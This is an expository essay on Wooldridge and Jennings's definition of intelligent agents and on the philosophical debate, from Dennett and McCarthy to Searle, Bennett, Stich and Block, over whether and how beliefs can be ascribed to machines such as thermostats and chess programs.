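# Wooldridge and Jennings on intelligent agents: beliefs, desires, intentions and commitments as mental attitudes

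## What Wooldridge and Jennings mean by an agent

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that decides for itself what to do to meet the objectives its designers set. The word covers systems as different as an email filter and the control system of a nuclear reactor, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995), the British computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed an influential one, which counts a system as an agent when the simplest consistent way to describe it is as having beliefs, desires and similar states of mind. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a machine that fits this description really has beliefs, and about what "really" would mean here.

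### The authors and the survey

When the survey appeared, Wooldridge worked at Manchester Metropolitan University and Jennings at Queen Mary & Westfield College in London. Wooldridge is now a professor at Oxford and has been elected a Fellow of the Royal Society, according to the University of Oxford's *12 Oxford scientists elected Fellows of the Royal Society* (2026). Jennings, now vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, won the 2026 research excellence award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's *Vice-Chancellor receives one of artificial intelligence's highest international honours*. IFAAMAS, the international foundation for research on autonomous agents, gave the survey special recognition in 2008.

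Agents were in fashion in the mid-1990s. The consultancy Ovum had forecast an agent industry worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000, and a British newspaper had predicted that agents would be the next breakthrough in software. Yet the computer scientist Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for researchers in artificial intelligence. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of a definition did little harm as long as people were building useful systems, but they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term that anybody could apply to anything.

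Wooldridge and Jennings sorted the research into three areas. Agent theory covers what an agent is and how to reason mathematically about its properties. Agent architectures are the hardware and software structures that would give a system those properties, and agent languages are programming languages for writing such systems. The survey is about single agents. Wooldridge and Jennings deliberately left out societies of agents, which other surveys had covered.

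### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants

Wooldridge and Jennings begin their account of agent theory with two ordinary sentences: "Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain" and "Michael worked hard because he wanted to possess a PhD." Both are examples of what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday practice of predicting and explaining what people do by attributing beliefs, wants, hopes and fears to them.

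A state of this kind is a mental attitude, such as believing, wanting or intending, directed at some content. A "that"-clause can usually express the content, as in "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown", the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*. Believing, in this usage, is roughly taking something to be the case. The encyclopedia counts among a person's beliefs a great many things she is not thinking about at the moment, such as that she has a head.

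The sentences about Janine and Michael each give only half of an explanation. Janine's belief about the rain explains the umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, and Michael's wish for a PhD explains his hard work only if he also believes that the work will help him get one. Listeners supply the missing half without noticing. This type of explanation needs both an attitude about how the world is and one about how the agent would like it to be, and Wooldridge and Jennings build that pairing into their account of agents.

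### The weak and the strong notion

Before bringing in beliefs and wants, Wooldridge and Jennings describe a weak notion of agency, which they expected few people to dispute. In this weak sense, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. One can picture it as a process that runs by itself in the background of a Unix computer.

Autonomy means that the system operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state. In *Applications of Intelligent Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge explain this by contrasting agents with the objects of object-oriented programming, which bundle data with the procedures ("methods") that work on the data. When one object calls another's method, the method runs, whereas an agent receives a request and its own code determines whether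 to carry it out. For example, a calendar object deletes an appointment whenever another part of the software calls its delete method, but a calendar agent could refuse the request because its owner has marked the appointment as fixed.

Reactivity is the capacity to perceive an environment and respond to changes in it in a timely way. The environment may be the physical world, a user, the Internet or a file system. For example, the small Unix program xbiff monitors a user's mailbox and changes an icon on the screen when new mail arrives.

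A pro-active system also takes the initiative to pursue a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings imagine a digital assistant that notices an email accepting its owner's paper for a conference. It alerts the owner and then, without prompting, searches databases for travel options and presents the cheapest and most convenient ones.

Finally, social ability is interaction with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language. A meeting scheduler that agrees on a date with other people's schedulers would have this ability. Wooldridge notes in his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* that millions of computers exchange data every day without having social ability in his sense. Cooperation is harder to get when the other party has its own goals, because the agent must then negotiate or even pay for it.

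Reactivity and pro-activeness are easy to program separately. Wooldridge points out that any procedure in an ordinary programming language is goal-directed in a modest way. It has a pre-condition, which must hold when it starts, and a post-condition, its goal, which holds when it finishes. But the procedure works only if nothing undermines the pre-condition while it is running, and running it makes sense only while somebody still has a reason to want the result. If the conference is cancelled while the assistant is booking flights, a plain procedure books them anyway. A program that reconsidered everything at each new event, on the other hand, might never book a flight. Wooldridge considered the problem of balancing reactivity and pro-activeness essentially open.

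The post-condition of a procedure is the goal its programmer wants it to achieve, and the procedure itself need not represent that goal. So even the weak notion of an agent, which sounds like plain engineering, uses a word from folk psychology, "goal", that can refer to the programmer's purpose as easily as to anything in the machine.

The 1995 survey includes all four properties in its weak notion of agency. In the later texts, a system is an agent if it acts autonomously in some environment, and an intelligent agent if it also has the other three properties. A thermostat is therefore an agent but not an intelligent one. It follows only two rules, switching the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is all right.

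The strong notion of agency adds a further condition. Wooldridge and Jennings report that many researchers in artificial intelligence reserve the word "agent" for a system that has the four properties and is also "either conceptualised or implemented using concepts that are more usually applied to humans". These concepts are typically knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers had gone on to use emotions, and others gave their programs a cartoon face, which is a much more superficial likeness to humans. The "or" in the definition is important because a programmer can think of a program as having beliefs without writing beliefs into it, or do the reverse.

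### The definition and the two groups of attitudes

According to the survey, agent theorists work with the strong notion. To define an agent, Wooldridge and Jennings borrow the term "intentional system" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It means a system whose behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. "Intentional" has its philosophical sense here, describing states that are about something, as Janine's belief is about the rain, rather than things done on purpose. "Rational" means, roughly, that the system acts to achieve its goals, and does not act against them, as far as its beliefs permit.

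Wooldridge and Jennings then define an agent as a system "whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance". There may be consistent accounts of a program's behaviour in terms of voltages, its source code, or its beliefs and desires. The program is an agent if the account in terms of beliefs and desires is the simplest. Wooldridge and Jennings do not say how to measure simplicity. They also call an agent a system that the intentional stance describes "most conveniently", but do not say for whom the description must be convenient.

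They go on to ask which attitudes such a description should use, and divide the candidates into two groups.

| Group | What the attitudes do | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Information attitudes | concern the information an agent has about its world | belief, knowledge |
| Pro-attitudes | in some way guide the agent's actions | desire, intention, obligation, commitment, choice |

Knowledge differs from belief because, on the usual view, a person can know only what is true. The list of pro-attitudes ends in an ellipsis in the manuscript of the survey, so Wooldridge and Jennings did not take it to be complete, and its members are of rather different kinds. A person can have desires that conflict or that they never act on, while an intention is closer to a decision. An obligation is usually owed to somebody. "Commitment" is ambiguous, since it can mean that an agent sticks to its own goal or that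 it owes something to another agent.

Wooldridge and Jennings leave open which combination of attitudes best describes agents, noting that there is some debate. They require only that a description include at least one information attitude and at least one pro-attitude. The umbrella example shows why both are needed. We cannot predict what Janine will do just from her belief that it will rain, since someone who enjoys getting wet would leave the umbrella at home. Nor can we predict it from her wish to stay dry without knowing what weather she expects. A rational agent bases its choices and intentions on information about the world, and much of agent theory consists of working out exactly how.

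### Why belief sentences block substitution

A theorist who wants to reason about attitudes with mathematical precision will naturally try to write them down in logic. The standard tool is first-order logic, which has names for things, predicates that hold of those things, and rules for deriving one statement from others. Wooldridge and Jennings show what goes wrong with the sentence "Janine believes Cronos is the father of Zeus". The obvious translation is

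Bel(Janine, Father(Zeus, Cronos)).

One fault is that the formula is ill-formed. A predicate such as Bel must take names of things as its arguments, but Father(Zeus, Cronos) is a complete statement, which is either true or false.

The other fault would remain even if one repaired the grammar. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so a logician may write Zeus = Jupiter. First-order logic allows one to replace a name by any other name for the same thing, and the replacement yields

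Bel(Janine, Father(Jupiter, Cronos)).

But Janine may never have heard the name Jupiter, or may think that Jupiter is somebody else, so her belief about Zeus does not imply that she believes anything about Jupiter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the same puzzle using Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that her colleague Clark Kent can, though they are the same man. The rule that fails in both cases is the substitutivity of identicals, also known as Leibniz's Law.

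Philosophers call a context referentially opaque when replacing an expression with another that refers to the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In most of logic, the value of a whole expression depends only on the values of its parts, so whether "p and q" is true depends only on whether p is true and whether q is true. But whether "Janine believes p" is true doesn't depend only on whether p is true, because she believes some falsehoods and is ignorant of many truths. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, the 1994 workshop version of their survey, Wooldridge and Jennings trace the point back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege separated an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, which is roughly how it presents that thing. Reference is enough to determine whether an ordinary sentence is true, but a belief sentence requires the sense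 of the expressions inside it.

The difficulty affects software as much as people. Suppose an email filter marks everything from the head of department as urgent, and Dr Smith has just become head of department, but nobody has updated the filter's records. It seems right to say that the filter believes mail from the head of department is urgent, but wrong to say that it believes mail from Dr Smith is urgent, because it won't mark her messages. A description of the filter's beliefs has to keep the distinctions the filter draws, even when both descriptions refer to the same person. Ordinary first-order logic cannot do this without modification, and the logics researchers use instead come with quite different ideas of what a belief is.

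### Three readings of "this program believes p"

If a scheduling program sends out invitations for a three o'clock meeting in a certain room, someone might say that the program believes the room is free. This can mean at least three things.

The speaker may be describing the program as an observer, meaning that treating it as if it held this belief is a good way to explain the invitations and predict what the program will do next. Wooldridge and Jennings take this view when they call the attitudes "abstraction tools", a convenient and familiar way to describe, explain and predict complex systems. A belief in this sense is an ascribed attitude. It implies nothing about what the computer's memory contains, and the way to argue against it is to show that the prediction fails or that a simpler description works as well.

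A designer might use nearly the same words before the program exists, as part of a specification. She might require the scheduler to believe a room is free once the booking system reports it free, to keep that belief until a contrary report arrives, and never to believe the room is both free and taken. Wooldridge and Jennings say that agent theories are "essentially specifications", and that architectures represent the move from specification to implementation. The programmer may meet these requirements in any way, but a program that breaks one is faulty. Checking for such a fault is harder than it sounds, because someone must first define which states of the running program count as believing that a room is free.

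Or the remark may report a stored state. In that case, a table in the program contains the entry free(room, 15:00), which the scheduler reads before it sends invitations and deletes when notified of another booking. Wooldridge and Jennings describe such an approach, in which an agent believes a formula if the formula is present in its belief data structure. One can check whether the program has this stored attitude by inspecting it.

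A program can fit one of these readings without fitting another. A programmer could compile the scheduler into fixed rules with no table of beliefs, and it might still meet the designer's requirement and be usefully described by an observer as having beliefs. Jennings and Wooldridge note that one can conceive a system in terms of agents and implement it with no corresponding software structures, although they expect this to be unusual at best. They have in mind whole agents as units of software, but the same is possible for a single belief. The opposite case is a program with a table labelled BELIEFS that no other part of the program ever consults. Its entries explain nothing that the program does, so a stored attitude has to be something the program reads and changes.

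All three readings occur within four pages of the 1995 survey, and Wooldridge and Jennings do not choose between them. Their definition fits the observer's reading, since simplicity and convenience are merits of a description. The word "implemented" in their strong notion suggests stored states. The most widely used logic of belief characterises an agent's beliefs by the situations the agent considers possible, and they approve of its neutrality about what goes on inside the agent. Researchers have defended each of the three readings, from Dennett's first essay on intentional systems in 1971 to the arguments of 2026 about language-model agents. How much an argument about a machine's beliefs proves depends on which reading the writer has in mind.

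## 1971–1991: Dennett and McCarthy on ascribing beliefs to machines

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained machine belief from the observer's point of view by asking how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. Suppose the player leaves a knight undefended as a trap, and the computer will lose a rook a few moves later if it takes the knight. The player has to predict whether the computer will take it.

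One method, the physical stance, is to start from the physical state of the machine and the laws of nature, and trace what the electric currents will do until the computer prints its move. This works in principle for any object, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to finish the calculation. People use the physical stance on computers mostly when something breaks. An example is predicting that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

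From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. If she has the program, she can predict the machine's move by going through the instructions with pencil and paper. She might list the legal moves, follow each one some way ahead, score the resulting positions and pick the best. She could also work at a lower level, where the parts are multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Her prediction will be right if nothing malfunctions.

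By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player can then also assume that the program is well designed. She asks what the most rational move would be for someone who wants checkmate, must obey the rules of chess and has the computer's information about the board. That person would see that taking the knight means losing a rook, so she predicts that the computer will not take the knight. She has used the intentional stance without knowing anything about the circuits or the code.

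The prediction is riskier than one from the design stance. If the program looks only two moves ahead, it will fall into the trap, and she could not have predicted this from the intentional stance. She may also misjudge what information the computer has, for instance about her habits as a player.

Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether the computer "really" has beliefs. The calculation would come out the same whether one called them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". Adopting the stance is a practical decision. A person can consistently treat the machine as a rational opponent during the game, as a design when rewriting the program, and as a physical object when repairing it.

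But stored information can explain a computer's moves only if the computer can act on it. An Arabian sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and reads no English has the information in one sense, though not in a sense that helps him act on it.

Dennett also recognised that the intentional stance takes intelligence for granted and so can't explain it. He compared this to a loan that the theorist must repay. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends "messages" to another has assumed a reader clever enough to understand them, and must eventually replace that reader with mechanisms that need no cleverness. Researchers in artificial intelligence work this way when they first describe a problem in terms of information and decisions, then turn that description into a program. The intentional description serves much like a designer's specification.

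### Grades of intentional system

In later papers Dennett graded intentional systems by whether their attitudes are about other attitudes. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has attitudes about attitudes, its own or another's. A third-order system might want another to believe that it wants something, and there are higher orders still. The chess program is a first-order system if the best way to predict it is to suppose that it wants to win the queen. It would be second-order if one had to suppose that it wants its opponent to believe the queen is safe.

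Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses a monkey's alarm call to show what evidence would separate the grades. The monkey may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. If the monkey calls whenever news of a leopard would help its companions in any of several ways, even when climbing a tree would not help, then only the second description covers all the calls. Dennett also spoke of a zero-order case, in which behaviour that seemed to need beliefs and desires has a simpler explanation.

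The grades classify the content of the attitudes, and imply nothing about whether a first-order system's beliefs are less real than a second-order system's.

### What makes a true believer

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further than he had ten years before, holding that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is to being a true believer". On this view, a system believes, for example, that the knight is a trap if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. An observer constructs the interpretation by ascribing the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it has had the chance to learn and what matters to it. She then ascribes the desires it ought to have and predicts that it will act to satisfy them.

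An obvious worry is that any object would count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it does stay there. He excludes the lectern because this description adds no predictive power. Whoever gives it already knows that the lectern will not move, and chooses the belief and desire to fit.

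But whether ascribing beliefs adds predictive power depends on how much the observer already knows, so people might be believers only to observers as ignorant as other people. Dennett replies with a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other motions, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in much the same way. Martians who did not notice this would have missed something real. Dennett concludes that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

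Dennett's test also becomes harder to pass as the behaviour becomes more varied. He points out that a simple thermostat could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train by the same mechanism, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, some geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being redesigned, until it becomes reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room it heats. He finds no particular point at which the thermostat starts to have beliefs.

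### McCarthy's two tests

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reached similar views while working on how to design intelligent programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. It is legitimate if the ascription tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely.

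A sceptic might say that beliefs become superfluous once one has the complete listing of a program, since one can find out what it will do by simulating it. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs even then:

- The listing does not reveal what state the program is in at a given moment, and the facts one can observe about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or require facts about the environment that nobody has.
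- Beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's example for debugging is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system will not run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that the job has just run, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works, and then look for the code that produced the false belief. McCarthy concedes that all six reasons come from the limits of what people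 can know and compute. They support the claim that ascribing beliefs to machines is useful more directly than the claim that it is legitimate.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy needed a definition of belief to say when an ascription is correct. For a single machine of known structure, one can write a predicate B(s, p), meaning that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one predicate that would work for every machine in every world.

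McCarthy therefore proposed a second-order definition, which applies to predicates instead of to sentences and states. It has the form β(W, M, B), and means that B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. B assigns beliefs to all the machine's states, and β gives the criteria for judging the complete assignment. An assignment is good if it agrees with reasonable ideas of what the machine would believe, even if the beliefs are false. If several assignments are reasonably good, the machine believes p in state s when all of them include p in that state.

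The observer chooses the language of the sentences. McCarthy does not assume that the machine contains any sentences, so the attitudes are ascribed to it and need not be stored in it.

McCarthy's worked example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too hot", "The room is too cold" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK.

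| Criterion for a good assignment | The thermostat |
|---|---|
| The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another | It does no reasoning, and the three beliefs leave nothing to derive |
| They change sensibly over time, through observation, inference or messages | Each new belief is an observation of the temperature |
| They are as consistent as possible | It has one of the three beliefs at a time, so they never conflict |
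| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | It turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot |
| It believes what it asserts, unless it has a reason to lie | It sends only commands to the furnace and asserts nothing |
| It has beliefs about its own beliefs, where these are appropriate | It has none, and does not believe that it believes the room is too hot |
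| The assignment uses as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour | Three are enough, with none about the weather or the battle of Waterloo |

McCarthy also uses the criterion of economy to rule out ascribing beliefs to stones, which neither change nor behave. He admits that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest intellectual benefit and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But thermostats measure temperature with many different mechanisms, and the three beliefs fit all of them.

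McCarthy used the language of belief to describe a fault in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats gave McCarthy two hypotheses to eliminate, but the plumber still had to find the valve.

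### How many good assignments are there?

The criteria for ascribing beliefs are vague, and two quite different assignments of beliefs might satisfy them equally well. McCarthy thought this improbable for systems of practical interest. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram by guessing a cipher that turns a plausible message into the given text. Solvers do not prove that their solution is unique, but they almost never find a second one unless the cryptogram is very short. He added that if radically different assignments were common, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs we ascribe to people we know.

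McCarthy's claim of uniqueness, which he argues by analogy, is weakest for the thermostat, the machine he analyses most fully. A thermostat has so few states that it resembles a very short cryptogram, the exception in his analogy. He mentions a second way of assigning beliefs to it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is not clear which assignment is better.

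The definition must also apply to more complex cases. McCarthy imagines a program that stores sentences in its memory, draws inferences from them and acts on the conclusions. Ideally, the definition would support ascribing to the program exactly the sentences its designer built in. He says he would be somewhat embarrassed if it supported an entirely different set as well or better. The criteria don't rule this out, so a good set of ascribed attitudes need not match the stored sentences.

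McCarthy considered his reasons for ascribing beliefs very similar to Dennett's, but he was more cautious about what a given program believes. He observed that the chess programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn on a certain square and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by attacking it. McCarthy thought this limitation accounted for many of their weaknesses.

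In his private notes, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy suggested that Dennett's justification might be "overly pragmatist", and wanted more analysis of how physical systems represent beliefs. He also thought Dennett required too complete a set of beliefs and goals before ascribing any. He thought that refusing to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat would be like starting the number system at 2 to convince people who doubt that numbers are useful.

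### Objections to the thermostat

The philosopher John Searle rejected the whole approach in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he quoted McCarthy's statement that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He asked readers to consider what it would take for the piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

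McCarthy's answer to the last point was to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he declined in advance to meet objections of the form "unless it also does X". On his view, a machine can have beliefs without having anxious ones. But his own test of legitimacy is harder to satisfy, because it requires the ascription to carry the same information about the machine as about a person. He grants that the thermostat does not understand the concept of "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language. When we hear that a person believes the room is too cold, we normally assume that the person understands the concept.

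Bennett offers a principled way to exclude thermostats without Searle's appeal to what everybody knows. In an argument that goes back to his 1976 book, he holds that attributing beliefs and desires is justified only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Because one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might run after one thing, climb for another and dig for a third, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. Its movements are alike in that each is a way to get food in the circumstances. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even without knowing which movements it will make.

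Bennett calls this the unity condition. A thermostat fails it because a single mechanism links one kind of input to one kind of output. A good chess program seems to meet the condition, because it may save its queen by moving it, blocking the attack with a pawn or capturing the attacker, and these moves have little in common on the board except that each saves the queen.

McCarthy and Bennett differ partly over what a belief should unify. McCarthy's three beliefs unify many designs of thermostat, whereas Bennett wants unity among the actions of a single system. Bennett's condition is, as he says, a matter of degree, so it does not sharply separate believers from other things. But it does explain why the thermostat seems a bad example, without requiring the system to be made of any particular material.

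### Believers who reason badly

The intentional stance assumes rationality, although people make mistakes. Dennett had explained why it makes this assumption. If a mouse believes that there is a cat to the left, one can predict that it will go right only by assuming that it draws the appropriate conclusion. Otherwise, the belief is compatible with any behaviour.

Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, objects that treating people as ideally rational makes their ordinary errors impossible to describe. In one of his examples, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. In another, a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter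 is worth 23 cents. Forgetfulness and poor arithmetic are coherent explanations, but an ideally rational system would never forget a relevant belief or get a sum wrong.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One is that departures from rationality are rare, because natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of it is harmless. The other reply is to allow for imperfect systems, with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Dennett had misgivings about this, and in 1971 he compared it to adding a chess rule that permits up to three illegal moves a game because poor players often make that many without noticing.

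Stich proposes that people measure others against themselves rather than an ideal. On his account, saying that someone believes p means that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert p. It is therefore easy to ascribe beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes, and hard to ascribe any to someone whose reasoning is very strange. This fits the lemonade stand well but is less helpful for machines. A machine may reason reliably in ways that no person does, and its beliefs would be harder to describe simply because it is unlike us.

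### The same behaviour from different machinery

Ned Block objected that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. After each remark by the person at the keyboard, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a human being, yet Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence on display is the programmers'. An observer could predict the machine's remarks by treating it as a rational speaker, so it seems to satisfy Dennett's condition for a true believer.

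No one could build Block's machine, because even if a person has only ten sensible things to type at each of thirty turns, the table must cover at least 10³⁰ conversations. Dennett uses this kind of growth to argue that a real system with rich behaviour must have compact and general ways of representing the world, so his test indirectly constrains what is inside. But Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, since he was asking what intelligence consists in. Dennett's reply therefore supports the test as evidence about machines people could actually encounter, but it does not establish that passing the test is all there is to believing.

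Dennett had wavered on a similar case. According to Stich, he allowed that we would be startled to discover that some "people" were puppets that Martians controlled remotely, and that this might upset our views about believers and moral agents. But the puppets would be as predictable as ever. Stich argues that if the discovery would matter, then our ordinary concept of belief includes something about the cause of behaviour.

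The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence in one's head, written in an inner code called the language of thought. In his view, the parts of the sentence correspond to the parts of the belief, and reasoning is a physical process that operates on such sentences. Mental attitudes such as beliefs would, on this account, be literally stored in the head.

In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of the hypothesis to prove correct, but he objected to treating it as obvious. He thought the empirical claim that people's behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and desires was beyond doubt. One can accept that claim and still doubt the further claim that a matching pattern of inner sentences produces the behaviour.

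Stich recounts Dennett's argument that people can share a belief without sharing an inner state. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. Jacques, Sherlock, Tom and Boris now all believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences are so different that it would be surprising if they shared any one inner state. Stich replies that they need only be in states similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. His reply still treats beliefs as inner states but gives up the idea that each belief is exactly one kind of inner state.

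By this time it was hard to say how real Dennett thought beliefs were. In 1981 he had called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. But Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes his 1987 description of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, though talk of them is indispensable in practice. Bennett suggested separating the question of whether statements such as "the animal believes that there is food here" are true from the question of whether there are items called beliefs. A person could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

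### Patterns and shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say exactly what he meant by a real pattern. He printed six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program produced them all by drawing the same alternating black and white bars, each ten dots wide, and adding varying amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in the frame with the least noise and have vanished in the one with the most.

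One can always send a frame by reporting each of its 900 dots in turn, at one bit per dot. Dennett calls this list the bit map. For a clear frame, a shorter message can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Specifying a dot's position takes ten bits, so nine wrong dots would add only about 90 bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett treats data as random when no description is shorter than the data itself. For him, a pattern is real if *some* description is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

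The number of bits saved depends on how one encodes the exceptions. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a plain list of the 225 positions would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map, although a cleverer code could still transmit such a frame in about 730 bits on average. The shortest description is not necessarily the one a person finds easiest to use.

Dennett gets from dots to beliefs by returning to a chess player, this time in the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, which is played out on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's complete physics. Yet some groups of cells move across the grid like objects, and in principle one can assemble them into a general-purpose computer that could play chess. By one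 estimate, the computer would occupy about 10¹³ cells.

An observer could predict the chess program's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by recognising which groups of cells stand for which moves and working out White's best move. The second method might fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may damage the machine. But it is so much shorter that the observer has plainly found a real pattern in the grid. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense. To predict that someone will duck when a brick flies towards him, we don't need to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

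This account can accommodate Stich's bad reasoners, because a description can be efficient even if it is sometimes wrong. The boy's arithmetic errors are noise around a largely rational pattern. But psychologists had found that many errors of reasoning are predictable, and so are not noise. A description that included them might be longer and more accurate, and the choice between the two descriptions would depend on what one wanted to predict.

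### Dennett's place among the realists

Dennett orders five positions from most to least realist about beliefs. Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism" comes first and holds that the pattern in behaviour is real only if a clearer version of it exists among structures in the brain. Donald Davidson, whom Dennett calls a regular realist, finds the pattern in what people say and do. Dennett's own "mild realism" is third, followed by Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Paul Churchland, at the far end, denies that there are beliefs and expects neuroscience to replace them with a better description.

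Against Rorty, Dennett points out that people get rich by betting on real patterns, whereas astrologers make money only by selling the patterns they claim to see. Against Churchland, he replies that a neuroscientific description might be more accurate but so cumbersome that it hardly improves on the bit map. Against Fodor, he presents a second set of frames, made by a quite different process that starts from blurred bars and repeatedly sharpens the contrast. The resulting stripes are almost the same as those from the original program. Definite beliefs might likewise be an effect of putting untidy brain processes into words.

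Dennett differs from Davidson over rival interpretations of a person's beliefs. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can go deeper. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently, and both predict her behaviour well over the years. Their predictions sometimes conflict, and in one case Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she will not. Even if Brown is right, Jones may count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order at dinner. If their records are equally good overall, Dennett sees no further fact that would settle which beliefs she really had.

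McCarthy had thought it very unlikely that two such interpretations would exist, and in 1981 Dennett had agreed that for human beings the possibility was practically negligible. The case of Ella shows that it is conceivable, but neither of them had evidence about how often it happens.

The measure of simplicity is also incomplete. A short description with many errors may serve one person better than a long one with few, and Dennett leaves the choice to the observer's purposes. A short description also need not mention beliefs. For example, "on when cold, off when hot" describes a thermostat's behaviour. To show that a system is a believer, one would have to compare the best description that uses beliefs with the best one that does not. Yoav Shoham did this informally for a light switch, and researchers have tried to do it with statistics since 2018.

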